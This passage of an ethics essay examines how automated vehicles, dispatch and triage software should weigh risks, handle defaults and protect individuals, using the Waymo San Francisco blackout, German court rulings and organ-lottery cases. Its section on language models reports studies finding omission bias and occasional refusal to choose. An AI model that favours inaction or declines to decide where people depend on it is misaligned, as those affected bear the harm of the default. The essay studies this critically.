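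But a planner also has to weigh people's risks against each other in ordinary driving. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an independent expert group, for the view that dilemmas are only the extreme case of managing risk. Suppose a vehicle overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road while a car approaches. If the vehicle stays close to the cyclist, the cyclist's risk of death is 4 in a billion. If it moves half a metre towards the middle, that risk falls to 1 in a billion, but each person in the approaching car now has a risk of 1 in a billion.

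| People in the approaching car | Deaths per billion overtakes, close to the cyclist | Deaths per billion overtakes, towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 |

The same setting governs every overtake a fleet makes, and a large fleet might make a billion of them, though no single one looks like a moral dilemma. A planner that counts the approaching car as one road user will always move towards the middle. This is the better choice for most traffic, since most cars carry one or two people, but the worse choice when a full minibus is coming. A worst-off rule also moves towards the middle every time, because a risk of 1 in a billion is lower than a risk of 4 in a billion.

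The vehicle could also wait behind the cyclist, which would only delay it. Waiting is often right, and the maximum acceptable risk is there partly to make the vehicle wait. But a vehicle that accepted no risk would never overtake or even pull out, which engineers call the freezing robot problem, and stopping can also be dangerous. Any vehicle that moves through traffic exposes some people to more risk than others, so its designer has to weight those risks even though crashes with a choice of victims are rare. That rarity is a good reason to set the weights mainly by how they affect people in everyday traffic.

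## When the system stops, refuses or hands the choice over

When triage or dispatch software stops, declines to answer or passes a case to a person, the people involved get the default in the meantime. Designers tend to treat the default as the safe option, but it also harms people. A vehicle that waits behind a cyclist usually delays its passengers by a few seconds, while a delay in triage or dispatch can lead to deaths.

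### A rule that leaves nothing to do

Suppose the lifeboat program has a rule that it may never let one person die in order to save another. If the boat goes south, the person in the north dies so that five can live, and if it goes north, five die so that one can live. The rule forbids both trips. If the boat stays in harbour, all six drown, but nobody dies in order to save anyone, so the rule allows this.

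| Rule | Go north | Go south | Stay in harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never let one person die to save another | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Never leave a reachable person to drown | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Survivors | 1 | 5 | 0 |

When a rescue boat cannot save everyone, a rule against leaving anyone to drown forbids every option, including staying put. Unless the programmer has planned for an empty list of options, the program will probably report an error and send no boat.

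This happens whenever the system can't help anyone without failing someone else it could have helped instead, which is usually the case when there isn't enough for everyone.

The view that we shouldn't add up people's claims doesn't support staying in harbour, since a coin toss gives each of the six a better chance. Even Taurek, on Muñoz's reading, thinks a rescuer who can easily save somebody must do so. A designer who thinks numbers don't count should therefore program a random draw.

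A default can also favour some people over others. If the software that allocates ventilators stops working, the machines stay with the patients who already have them, and if dispatch software stops, ambulances continue to whoever called first.

Sometimes the default is the right choice. Many people think a van should stay in its lane rather than swerve onto a pavement where someone is standing, because harming a person seems worse than failing to help one. A designer can state that reason and others can challenge it, but there is no such reason when the van stays in its lane only because its list of options is empty.

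### The paralysis argument

The idea that harming is worse than failing to help can lead to inaction. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) describes this idea as a constraint on harming: other things being equal, we have more reason to avoid causing a harm than to avoid allowing a similar one. Mogensen and MacAskill claim in *The paralysis argument* (2021) that anyone who accepts the usual form of this constraint should do as little as possible.

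Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, use the example of driving to the cinema. The drive slightly changes the traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children are born. Decades later, some of those people will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and other fatal accidents will be prevented.

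1. Almost anything you do will indirectly harm some people and benefit others.
2. You have no reason to expect the benefits to be larger than the harms.
3. Reasons against causing harm are weightier than reasons to benefit people.
4. So the indirect effects count against almost anything you do, and you should do as little as possible.

Suppose an action will cause *h* deaths on average and prevent the same number, and that causing a death counts *k* times as much as preventing one. The balance is then

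*h* − *kh* = −(*k* − 1)*h*

If *k*, the weight given to harms relative to benefits, is 1, the harms and benefits cancel out. If *k* is 2 and the drive causes and prevents 0.01 deaths each on average over the centuries, the balance is −0.01 lives, which seems a lot to lose for an evening at the cinema. Staying at home also changes who is born, but on this view you only allow the resulting harms rather than cause them.

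Mogensen and MacAskill base their own response on the fact that most versions of the constraint have a limit. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the standard example, in which you may not kill one person to save three but may kill one to save billions. If you devote your life to improving the distant future, the expected benefits may be large enough to outweigh the harms, even when the harms count for more. They think the most promising course is to accept this demanding morality, which avoids paralysis but leaves little time for leisure.

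Another reply is to judge the drive by each person's prospects, as Frick does with vaccines. As far as anyone can tell, the drive is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so nobody has a complaint in advance. This works for people who are already alive, but it is unclear how it applies to people who will exist only if you make the drive. It also makes the permission to drive depend on not knowing who will die as a result. If a program could forecast who they were, those people would have a strong complaint.

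One could also deny that such distant harms are things the driver does, since they result from other people's free choices. This fits how we normally assign blame. But some harms of this kind do seem to count. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers past a school at closing time, its designer can't avoid responsibility just because the drivers chose to follow the directions. Anyone who programs the constraint has to decide how far along the chain of consequences to look.

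Lastly, one could give up the asymmetry and count harms and benefits equally. That removes the premise the argument depends on, but also the protection many people want from the constraint.

The problem is less severe for a program whose actions clearly do more good than harm. Suppose one ambulance trip in 20 saves a life and one in a million kills a pedestrian. The trips remain worthwhile unless causing a death counts more than 50,000 times as much as preventing one. But an absolute rule against raising anyone's risk of death would forbid every trip. Such a rule forbids more actions as the software gets better at predicting small risks.

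### Do language models prefer to do nothing?

Some systems favour inaction even though nobody gave them a rule against causing harm. Omission bias is a preference for inaction even when it leads to an outcome one would otherwise reject. It is common in people, and researchers have also found it in large language models, which people increasingly ask for advice on moral decisions.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but showed a stronger omission bias when costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules. The same bias appeared in a further study with 490 participants, where every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". Rewording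 the question could therefore change the advice even when the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models kept both biases in more realistic situations, whereas the human participants did not show them.

A larger test, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), separates a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome by using two versions of each of its 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely.

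| Version | Question | Result of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The friend waits for the driver's word | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | The deer goes on suffering |
| The friend is about to kill the deer | Will you stop your friend? | The deer dies quickly |

Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live will answer no and then yes. Answering no twice indicates omission bias, and answering yes twice indicates the opposite, action bias.

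Across eight models, the share of scenarios in which a model answered no twice ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models. The larger model had less omission bias in each of three families, with the rate falling from 55% to 30% for Gemma, 49% to 11% for Llama and 27% to 17% for Qwen. Lee and colleagues also tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, and found rates between 6% and 25%. They did not test the newest models, which may do better.

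These rates apply to hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each scenario under five moral theories and kept the scenarios where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On a random selection from the whole pool, the eight models' average rate was 17%, compared with 30% for the hard cases.

A model with a low rate of omission bias can still be unreliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, but it answered yes to both versions in 23% of scenarios and contradicted itself in 29% overall. The larger Llama model contradicted itself in only 16%. If one outcome is better, a model that gives the same answer to both versions, whether yes or no, gets exactly one of them wrong.

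Changing the instructions moved some of the errors from one kind to the other.

| Instruction to the model | Two noes | Two yeses | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

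Step-by-step reasoning helped most on average. Lee and colleagues traced 517 cases in which a model had first answered no twice. With step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to two yeses. Asking for a tentative answer first made things worse, perhaps because a model that starts with inaction then justifies it. Developers cannot rely on the averages, since stating a principle first raised the smaller Llama model's rate from 49% to 90%.

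The test has a weakness, because inaction is always the answer "no". A model with the other bias Cheung and colleagues reported, a tendency to say "no", would look biased towards inaction even if it had no view about acting. Some questions would need a wording in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

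Lee and colleagues also told the models not to refuse, so their results can't show how often a model would decline to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then asked again for a choice, which a dispatcher with two emergencies may not have time to do.

The same method would work on a dispatch program. A tester can run one test with the lifeboat in harbour when both calls come in, and another with it already at sea and heading north, equally far from both sandbanks. If the program sends the boat south in the first test but lets it continue north in the second, the default determines the choice. The tester can then raise the number of people in the south from five to fifty and see whether the program ever turns the boat.

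### The San Francisco blackout

The most thoroughly documented case of automated systems stopping in large numbers followed a power outage and involved no moral dilemma. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

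Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a vehicle also asks a human remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some vehicles remained stopped at the intersections.

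*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, describes the effects on emergency crews.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the substation fire, where they have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
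| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that Waymo moved is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless vehicles than at any other time that day |

City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The filing doesn't record what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance. According to the filing, city records undercount the problems because staff were too busy to report them.

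The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. The first figure seems to come from misreading Waymo's filing, which counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including repeat stops by the same vehicle. Waymo adds that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that the vehicle eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them.

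That percentage would be the same if the other 4% had happened over a year on empty streets. Each stop counts separately, so the percentage can't show whether many happened at once or whether one held up an ambulance.

The vehicles were waiting for confirmation, not refusing to choose between people. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service. They make sense for a single car on an ordinary night, because the car waits a few seconds and a person may notice a danger it has missed. The harm came from hundreds of cars following the same rule on the same evening.

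In a simple model, this can happen suddenly. Suppose 100 cars share 10 remote assistants, and their requests arrive evenly. Each request takes half a minute to answer, so the assistants can answer 20 a minute.

| Driving time between a car's requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 5 |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 60 |
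| 1 minute | 4 minutes | 80 |

When the time between requests drops from four minutes to two, three times as many cars are stopped. The true number would probably be higher, because stopped cars block others. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company wouldn't say how many assistants it had for each vehicle, or how long the stopped vehicles had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't run this calculation with real figures.

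It is also hard to say whether the caution saved more people than it endangered. Suppose the 40-minute delay raised the ambulance patient's risk of dying by one percentage point, and that the cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 dark signals. The confirmations would then have had to prevent one death per 700,000 crossings to offset that delay. That rate seems high for slow crossings at a four-way stop, but the one percentage point is a guess.

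Waymo has since changed its system so that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so one person's decision can replace hundreds of separate requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that a Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

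The fix covers dark traffic lights, but the next big jam had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets. In a letter to the state about the jam, the mayor blamed growing crowds and traffic.

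### Choosing the default in advance

A designer can begin by treating "do nothing" as an option and estimating who gets hurt under it. In the lifeboat program, that means adding a third row to the north and south options, with six expected deaths. For a car at a dark traffic signal, it means estimating the harm to everyone the car holds up as well as the risk of a crash. The estimate will be rough, but leaving it out has the same effect as assuming that doing nothing harms no one.

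Before ordering a system to stop, regulators should also compare the risk of stopping it with the risk of letting it run. In November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had taken Waymo off its freeways after incidents in construction zones. Some passengers will now travel with human drivers instead, and Waymo says its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers do. That figure may not hold near roadworks, and the state may well be right to protect road workers.

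The next decision is how long to wait for a person. Suppose the lifeboat program is 90% sure that the five people are in the south and the one is in the north, and a coastguard officer could check the cameras and be certain. If the boat leaves at once for the south, it saves an average of

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 people

If the program waits *t* minutes for the officer, and each minute loses 3% of the lives it could have saved, it saves 5 × (1 − 0.03*t*) lives. Waiting is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about 2.7 minutes. After a minute without an answer, the program should base its decision on how much longer the officer is likely to take, not on the minute already lost. In a backlog, that depends on the length of the queue, so the program needs a count of the other requests waiting. Better still, the boat can head south while the officer checks, and turn round if the program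 was wrong.

In a blackout or an earthquake, many vehicles will request help at the same time, so staffing for a normal day will leave too few assistants. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so somebody may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats every vehicle as independent.

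The order of the queue matters too. Suppose one assistant needs a minute for each request, and the first car in the queue is holding up 2 people while the second is holding up a bus with 40. Answering in order of arrival makes people wait a total of 82 minutes, and answering the second car first reduces that to 44. If a third car is blocking an ambulance, it should probably go before both, because the patient could die and the bus passengers would only lose a few minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system for its operational problems, but it isn't clear whether the number of people affected changes a problem's priority.

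The program also needs a fallback rule for when nobody answers in time. A car could cross slowly, as at a four-way stop, or pull out of traffic and park. Smith would like the industry's standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He says a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, in which a person has to be ready to take over, if it would simply pause in a busy lane where a human driver would not. Geisslinger's planner already has a fallback, which is to choose the path with the lowest risk when no path meets its limits.

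The obvious fallback for the lifeboat is to go to the larger group. If the people responsible can't agree on that, a coin toss or a weighted lottery is still better than staying in harbour.

Software that hands a choice to a person must also give them the information and time to make it. On the evening of the blackout, the company's default meant that firefighters and police spent time moving stalled cars themselves. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that they had become "a default roadside assistance", which could delay their response to life-and-death calls.

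California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local officials electronically order vehicles out of an emergency area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks jam, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. A car whose software can't find a way to move may stay put even if its operator answers and sends the order on time. San Francisco's agencies also want companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, test them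 with the city and update them as the fleets grow.

Testing vehicles one at a time will not reveal this kind of failure. A company could simulate its whole fleet in a blackout, with the usual number of assistants and then with none, and measure how long the cars block the road and how many people they hold up. It could repeat the test with twice as many cars. In the example with 100 cars that each ask for help every four minutes, doubling the fleet while keeping the same ten assistants raises the number of cars standing still at any moment from 20 to 120.

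## Protecting individuals while still counting numbers

Sending the lifeboat to the larger group leaves somebody to drown, but it doesn't endanger anyone who would otherwise have been safe. Some other ways of saving more people do put safe people in danger. A program that counted only survivors would kill a healthy person whose organs could save two patients, and would switch off one patient's ventilator if the machine could then keep four others alive. Refusing to count people may seem the obvious way to prevent this.

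### A lottery for organs

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Y will die without a new heart, and Z will die without new lungs. No suitable organs are available from people who have already died, but killing one healthy person, A, would provide the organs to save them both. Y and Z propose giving everyone a number so that doctors don't choose the victim. Whenever one death would save two or more patients, a central computer would pick a donor at random.

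Suppose that in a country of a million people, 400 die each year because they can't get an organ, and each donor could save four of them. The lottery would kill 100 people a year and save 400. Everyone's yearly risk of dying, either for lack of an organ or in the lottery, would fall from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The argument from equal prospects, which supports sending the lifeboat south, therefore implies that everyone should want the lottery. Harris adds that the risk of being chosen might be lower than the risk of dying on the roads, which few people worry about.

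The usual answer is that killing A is worse than letting Y and Z die. Y and Z reply that they are as innocent as A, and that a doctor who refuses to save them prefers A's life only because A was luckier. Harris argues that objectors beg the question if they just repeat that the lottery involves killing, because they have to explain why killing differs so much from failing to save.

Some people who accept adding up lives also reject the lottery. Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agrees with Harris about killing and letting die, and thinks a voluntary scheme would answer the charge of unfairness. But he objects that members could ruin their hearts with rich food and get new ones from people who had looked after theirs, so health would get worse and more people might die in the long run. Harris would exclude patients who brought their illness on themselves, but Singer doubts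 that anyone could identify them, since diet, driving, work and sport all affect the need for an organ.

Singer's objection depends on how people would behave. If organ failure were pure bad luck, the objection would no longer apply and the 100 killings a year would continue. An opponent of aggregation can offer A a firmer defence. Neither Y nor Z has more to lose than A does, so neither can claim that the outcome matters more to them than to A. The only reason to kill A is the combined loss of Y and Z, which no one person suffers. If a combined loss can justify killing A, A's safety depends on how many other people happen to be ill.

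### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 raised a similar question. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that somebody meant to use as a weapon, if nothing else would stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, and the Ethics Commission on driverless cars started from that ruling.

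The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew are helpless, and that a state which kills them to save others treats them as objects. They rejected several defences of the law. They did not accept that the people on board could be killed because they are doomed anyway, since a life has the same protection however little of it is left, and people on the ground can rarely be sure the passengers will die. They called the claim that passengers accept the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". They agreed that the state must also protect the people below, but only by means that the constitution allows.

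The ruling would have let the state shoot at an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, if the federal government had had the authority to use military weapons in such cases. Attackers can save themselves by giving up. When only attackers were on board, the judges did weigh the lives the state would take against those it would save. They also said the state generally has wide discretion in how it protects life. So the ruling forbids killing innocent people to save a larger number, but doesn't require a rescue service to ignore how many people need help.

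The ban can have terrible consequences. If 100 people are on board, 1,000 are below, and the attack is certain to succeed unless the plane is shot down, refusing to shoot means that 1,000 more people die and none of the passengers are saved.

### Patients whom a score writes off

During the pandemic, disability organisations in the United States feared that hospitals would try to save more lives at their members' expense. A 2010 document in Alabama allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia, and it seemed to exclude people by age. Two advocacy groups complained to the civil rights office of the federal health department, HHS. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that the state withdrew the document within days. Alabama promised not to single out particular disabilities or use strict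 age cutoffs, and the office closed the case without a finding of liability.

Pennsylvania also revised its plan after a complaint, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020) reports that a national coalition had filed nearly a dozen such complaints by the time Tennessee settled in June 2020. Federal guidance favoured assessing each patient individually but allowed age as one possible clinical factor, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *CSC Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021). Allowing age matters for survival because the rules that used it saved the most lives in the Rochester simulations.

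Refusing to add up claims would not have solved the problem in Alabama. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient without a disability or five disabled patients, who each need a fifth as much. Any patient saved would live another 20 years, but the hospital's software counts a year with a disability as 0.7 of a year.

| | Score per patient | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| One patient without a disability | 20 | 20 |
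| Five disabled patients | 14 | 70 |

A program that compares patients one against one gives the drug to the single patient, whose score of 20 is higher than each disabled patient's 14, and five people die. It would do the same if there were fifty disabled patients. A program that adds up the scores saves the five despite the discount. A rule about what may go into a score, such as a ban on discounting years lived with a disability, protects disabled patients in both programs.

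### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that lawmakers must protect disabled people from discrimination if hospitals have to choose whom to treat (Reuters, *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment*, 2021). Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act.

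According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), the section applied when intensive care ran short at least partly because of an infectious disease. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree on a decision. They could consider only each patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty as such. The law also banned ex post triage, which means taking a bed or ventilator away from one patient to give it to another.

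The ban can lead to more deaths. If the last ventilator goes to the patient in the earlier example who needs it for 20 days, leaving it there saves 0.7 lives on average, while moving it to the four who need it for 5 days each saves 2.8. The four may also be denied it only because they fell ill a day too late.

There are still good reasons for the ban. A patient who could lose a ventilator at any moment has to worry about everyone who arrives at the hospital. People who recover slowly, as some disabled people do, would be most likely to lose their machines, and some patients might avoid hospital for fear of this. But a ban could also make doctors reluctant to start a treatment that might not work, since they could not later give the machine to someone else.

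Doctors, including two emergency and intensive care specialists from Bremerhaven, challenged the law. In a decision dated September 2025 and published that November, the court declared section 5c void. It found that the section restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to impose that restriction because the matter belongs to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether a ban on reallocating ventilators is acceptable in itself. In 2006 it had also found that federal lawmakers lacked the necessary power, but it had still ruled on the substance.

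The doctors' chamber in Bremen saw the decision as a victory for freedom of treatment (Ärztekammer Bremen, *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert*, 2025). But the 2021 duty to protect disabled people still applies, and the states may now pass their own rules.

In the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026), the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, asks the German states to keep the ban on reallocating any treatment that still makes medical sense. It also asks them to forbid doctors from comparing the odds of patients who each have a real chance of survival.

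The second demand would make a system less sensitive to how many people live. If two patients with survival chances of 0.8 and 0.2 need the same bed, choosing the patient with the better chance saves 0.8 people on average, and drawing lots saves 0.5. But the alliance worries that doctors will associate a disability with poor prospects. Suppose a doctor puts a disabled patient's chance at 0.5 when it is really 0.8, and the other patient's chance is 0.7. Ranking by the doctor's estimates then saves 0.7 people on average, and drawing lots saves 0.75. The demand makes sense if estimates are often that wrong, but if they are mostly right, it leads to more deaths, and better estimates would help more patients than a lottery.

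### Four designs on the same cases

A designer who wants to protect individuals could choose full anti-aggregation, with a coin toss for ties, or limited aggregation. The designer could also add a constraint on harming, so that the system first removes any option that would kill or injure someone in the course of helping others, then picks the remaining option with the largest total. Or the designer could guarantee each side at least a 10% chance and otherwise favour the larger total.

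The table shows how each of them applies on its own to five cases, assuming that the million headaches add up to more harm than one death, that the patients competing for the ventilator have equal chances, and that the aircraft's passengers would otherwise die within minutes.

| Case | Full anti-aggregation | Constraint on harming | Limited aggregation | Floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue one person or five from drowning | Coin toss | Five | Five | Five, nine times in ten |
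| Save one life or cure a million headaches | One life | Headaches | One life | Headaches, nine times in ten |
| Kill one person for organs to save five | Coin toss | Never | Kills | Kills, nine times in ten |
| Take one patient's ventilator to save four | Coin toss | Never | Takes it | Takes it, nine times in ten |
| Shoot down 100 passengers to save 1,000 people | Shoots | Never | Shoots | Shoots, nine times in ten |

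Full anti-aggregation alone does not protect A. A and each of the five patients stand to lose their lives, so their claims tie, and the program tosses a coin to decide whether to kill A. It would do the same if killing A saved only one patient. The result is worse in the aircraft case. Each passenger would lose a few minutes of life and someone on the ground would lose decades, so the person on the ground has the stronger claim, and the program would shoot down 100 people to save that one person.

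Hardly anyone who refuses to add up claims would kill A. But their reason is a belief about killing, which someone who counts lives in a rescue can also hold, as Tomlin pointed out. Of the four rules, only a constraint on harming forbids all three killings, and under that rule the lifeboat still goes to the five.

The constraint does not protect the dying person in the second row, because curing headaches harms nobody in the sense it covers. Enough headaches would therefore outweigh that person's life. Limited aggregation deals with that case, and a designer can use both rules by first removing options that harm someone, then setting aside claims that are too slight, and then choosing the largest total. This combination saves the five, saves the life rather than curing the headaches, and never kills A. It still has the ambiguities of limited aggregation, so the designer must decide which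 claims are too slight.

Harris would ask why harming should matter so much. One answer is that some harms involve using the victim, which we can test by imagining that the person who loses was never there. Without A, the plan to save Y and Z would have no organs, so the plan uses A as a source of organs. Without the person on the northern sandbank, the boat could still save the five in the south, so going south doesn't use that person. This answer doesn't explain everything. Shooting down an aircraft would protect the people below just as well if it carried no passengers, so it doesn't use the passengers, yet the court thought that they had a right not to be killed. A designer who agrees with the court needs a constraint on harming people as well as on using them.

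The transplant case may also persuade people for the wrong reasons. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, calls it "a dirty example" because it brings in other beliefs, such as that doctors must not kill their patients and that the people who need organs are old or to blame for their illness. That is a reason to be careful about using our horror at the case to decide how strong a constraint should be elsewhere. That horror also doesn't support the coin toss on the sandbanks, where nobody proposes to kill anyone.

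A constraint on harming leaves the person in the north with no chance of rescue, so anyone who thinks everyone should have one will still object. Guaranteeing each group at least a 10% chance would partly answer that objection, but the boat would then save 4.6 people on average instead of 5. That loss may be justified for people who would otherwise lose out in every emergency, such as the residents of a remote valley, although it becomes large when the groups are very unequal in size.

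### When does leaving someone behind become harming them?

A programmer needs a definition of harm. A simple one is that an option harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the system did nothing. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Option | Person who loses | Chance of living if the system does nothing | Chance of living under the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the lifeboat south | Person in the north | 0 | 0 |
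| Take A's organs | A | Nearly 1 | 0 |
| Move a ventilator | Patient using it | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Swerve onto a pavement | Pedestrian | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Shoot down an aircraft | Passenger | 0.01 | 0 |

Only the lifeboat case meets this definition. Unlike a rule against letting one person die to save another, the definition also allows the boat to leave harbour. In practice it needs a small tolerance, because even an ambulance trip slightly raises the risk to pedestrians.

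The definition of harming is hard to apply when "doing nothing" can mean two things. New York's guideline gives each patient a ventilator for a trial period and then decides whether to continue. If the program keeps the machine running unless somebody intervenes, moving it to another patient counts as harming the first. If the program returns every machine to a common pool after five days, the first patient only fails to get it again, so the constraint doesn't apply, even though the patient still dies. A designer could avoid almost any constraint on harming by changing the default.

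Daily Philosophy's *The Ethics of Organ Transplants*, a popular article, treats letting a long-stay intensive care patient die to free the bed as the same kind of problem as killing someone for organs. The comparison seems hasty because a ventilator, unlike a person's heart, belongs to the hospital. But it is hard to say what right a patient has to a ventilator they are already using, and German judges have not settled the question.

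The lifeboat can run into the same difficulty. Suppose it is already on its way north to rescue one person when five people call from the south. Turning the boat round looks like harming the person in the north if we compare it with letting the boat continue, but not if we compare it with never having launched the boat. A lifeboat service could say that no one has a claim to the boat until it reaches them. A hospital could say that a patient keeps a ventilator from the first breath until treatment stops making medical sense. People can rely on either rule if the service publishes it before the emergency.

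Steering a skidding van raises a similar problem. A constraint based on risk would depend on how much danger each group was in before the turn, and small errors in estimating that danger could change the answer.

These are good reasons to doubt that the line between harming and not helping is sharp, but they don't show that a system should ignore numbers when everybody is on the same side of it. Before the boat leaves harbour, all six people need rescue and none of them has been promised anything. However we define harm, going south harms the person in the north no more than going north harms the five.

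### Constraints that give way

Most versions of the constraint stop protecting A when enough lives are at stake, which troubles anyone who wants real protection for A. If the limit is 1,000, a program will spare A when 999 patients need something from A's body, but kill A when one more patient falls ill.

An opponent of aggregation can object that counting numbers at all leads to limits on the constraint against killing. Yet anyone who accepts such a limit already believes that large numbers can justify even killing, and so has less reason to think that numbers are irrelevant when nobody has to be killed. Someone who rejects every limit can keep the constraint absolute and still send the boat to the larger group, because doing so doesn't break the constraint.

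In extreme cases, a program can treat the constraint as absolute while a human takes responsibility for any exception. The 2006 ruling left room for something like this. The judges held that parliament may not authorise the killing of innocent passengers in advance, but declined to decide how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. The drawback is that a hijacked aircraft may leave only minutes for a decision, and a person who expects a trial may hesitate even when acting would be right. But the arrangement does prevent one mistaken limit in a program from leading to many killings.

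### False and inflated totals

A system that responds to the number of lives at stake will also respond to false numbers. Harris asks whether anyone could be sure that the survival lottery was safe from unscrupulous programmers. In the aircraft case, the danger was honest error. The German pilots' association told the court that fighter pilots can get only a limited view of a suspicious aircraft, so the hijackers' aims usually remain uncertain until the end. The cabin crews' union added that the situation on board could change within seconds.

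The size of the total makes such uncertainty more dangerous. Suppose there are 100 passengers, who will die if there is an attack and live if the alarm is false. If *G* people are below and *p* is the chance that the attack is real, a program that minimises expected deaths will shoot whenever

*p* × (*G* + 100) > 100

| People below | Lowest chance of a real attack at which the program shoots |
|---|---|
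| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |

The program would shoot down an aircraft that was almost certainly harmless if there were a full stadium below. Anyone who wanted to kill the passengers would only have to exaggerate the number of people in danger. This is a strong argument for a constraint on harming that holds whatever the total, because a false total then couldn't lead the system to kill people.

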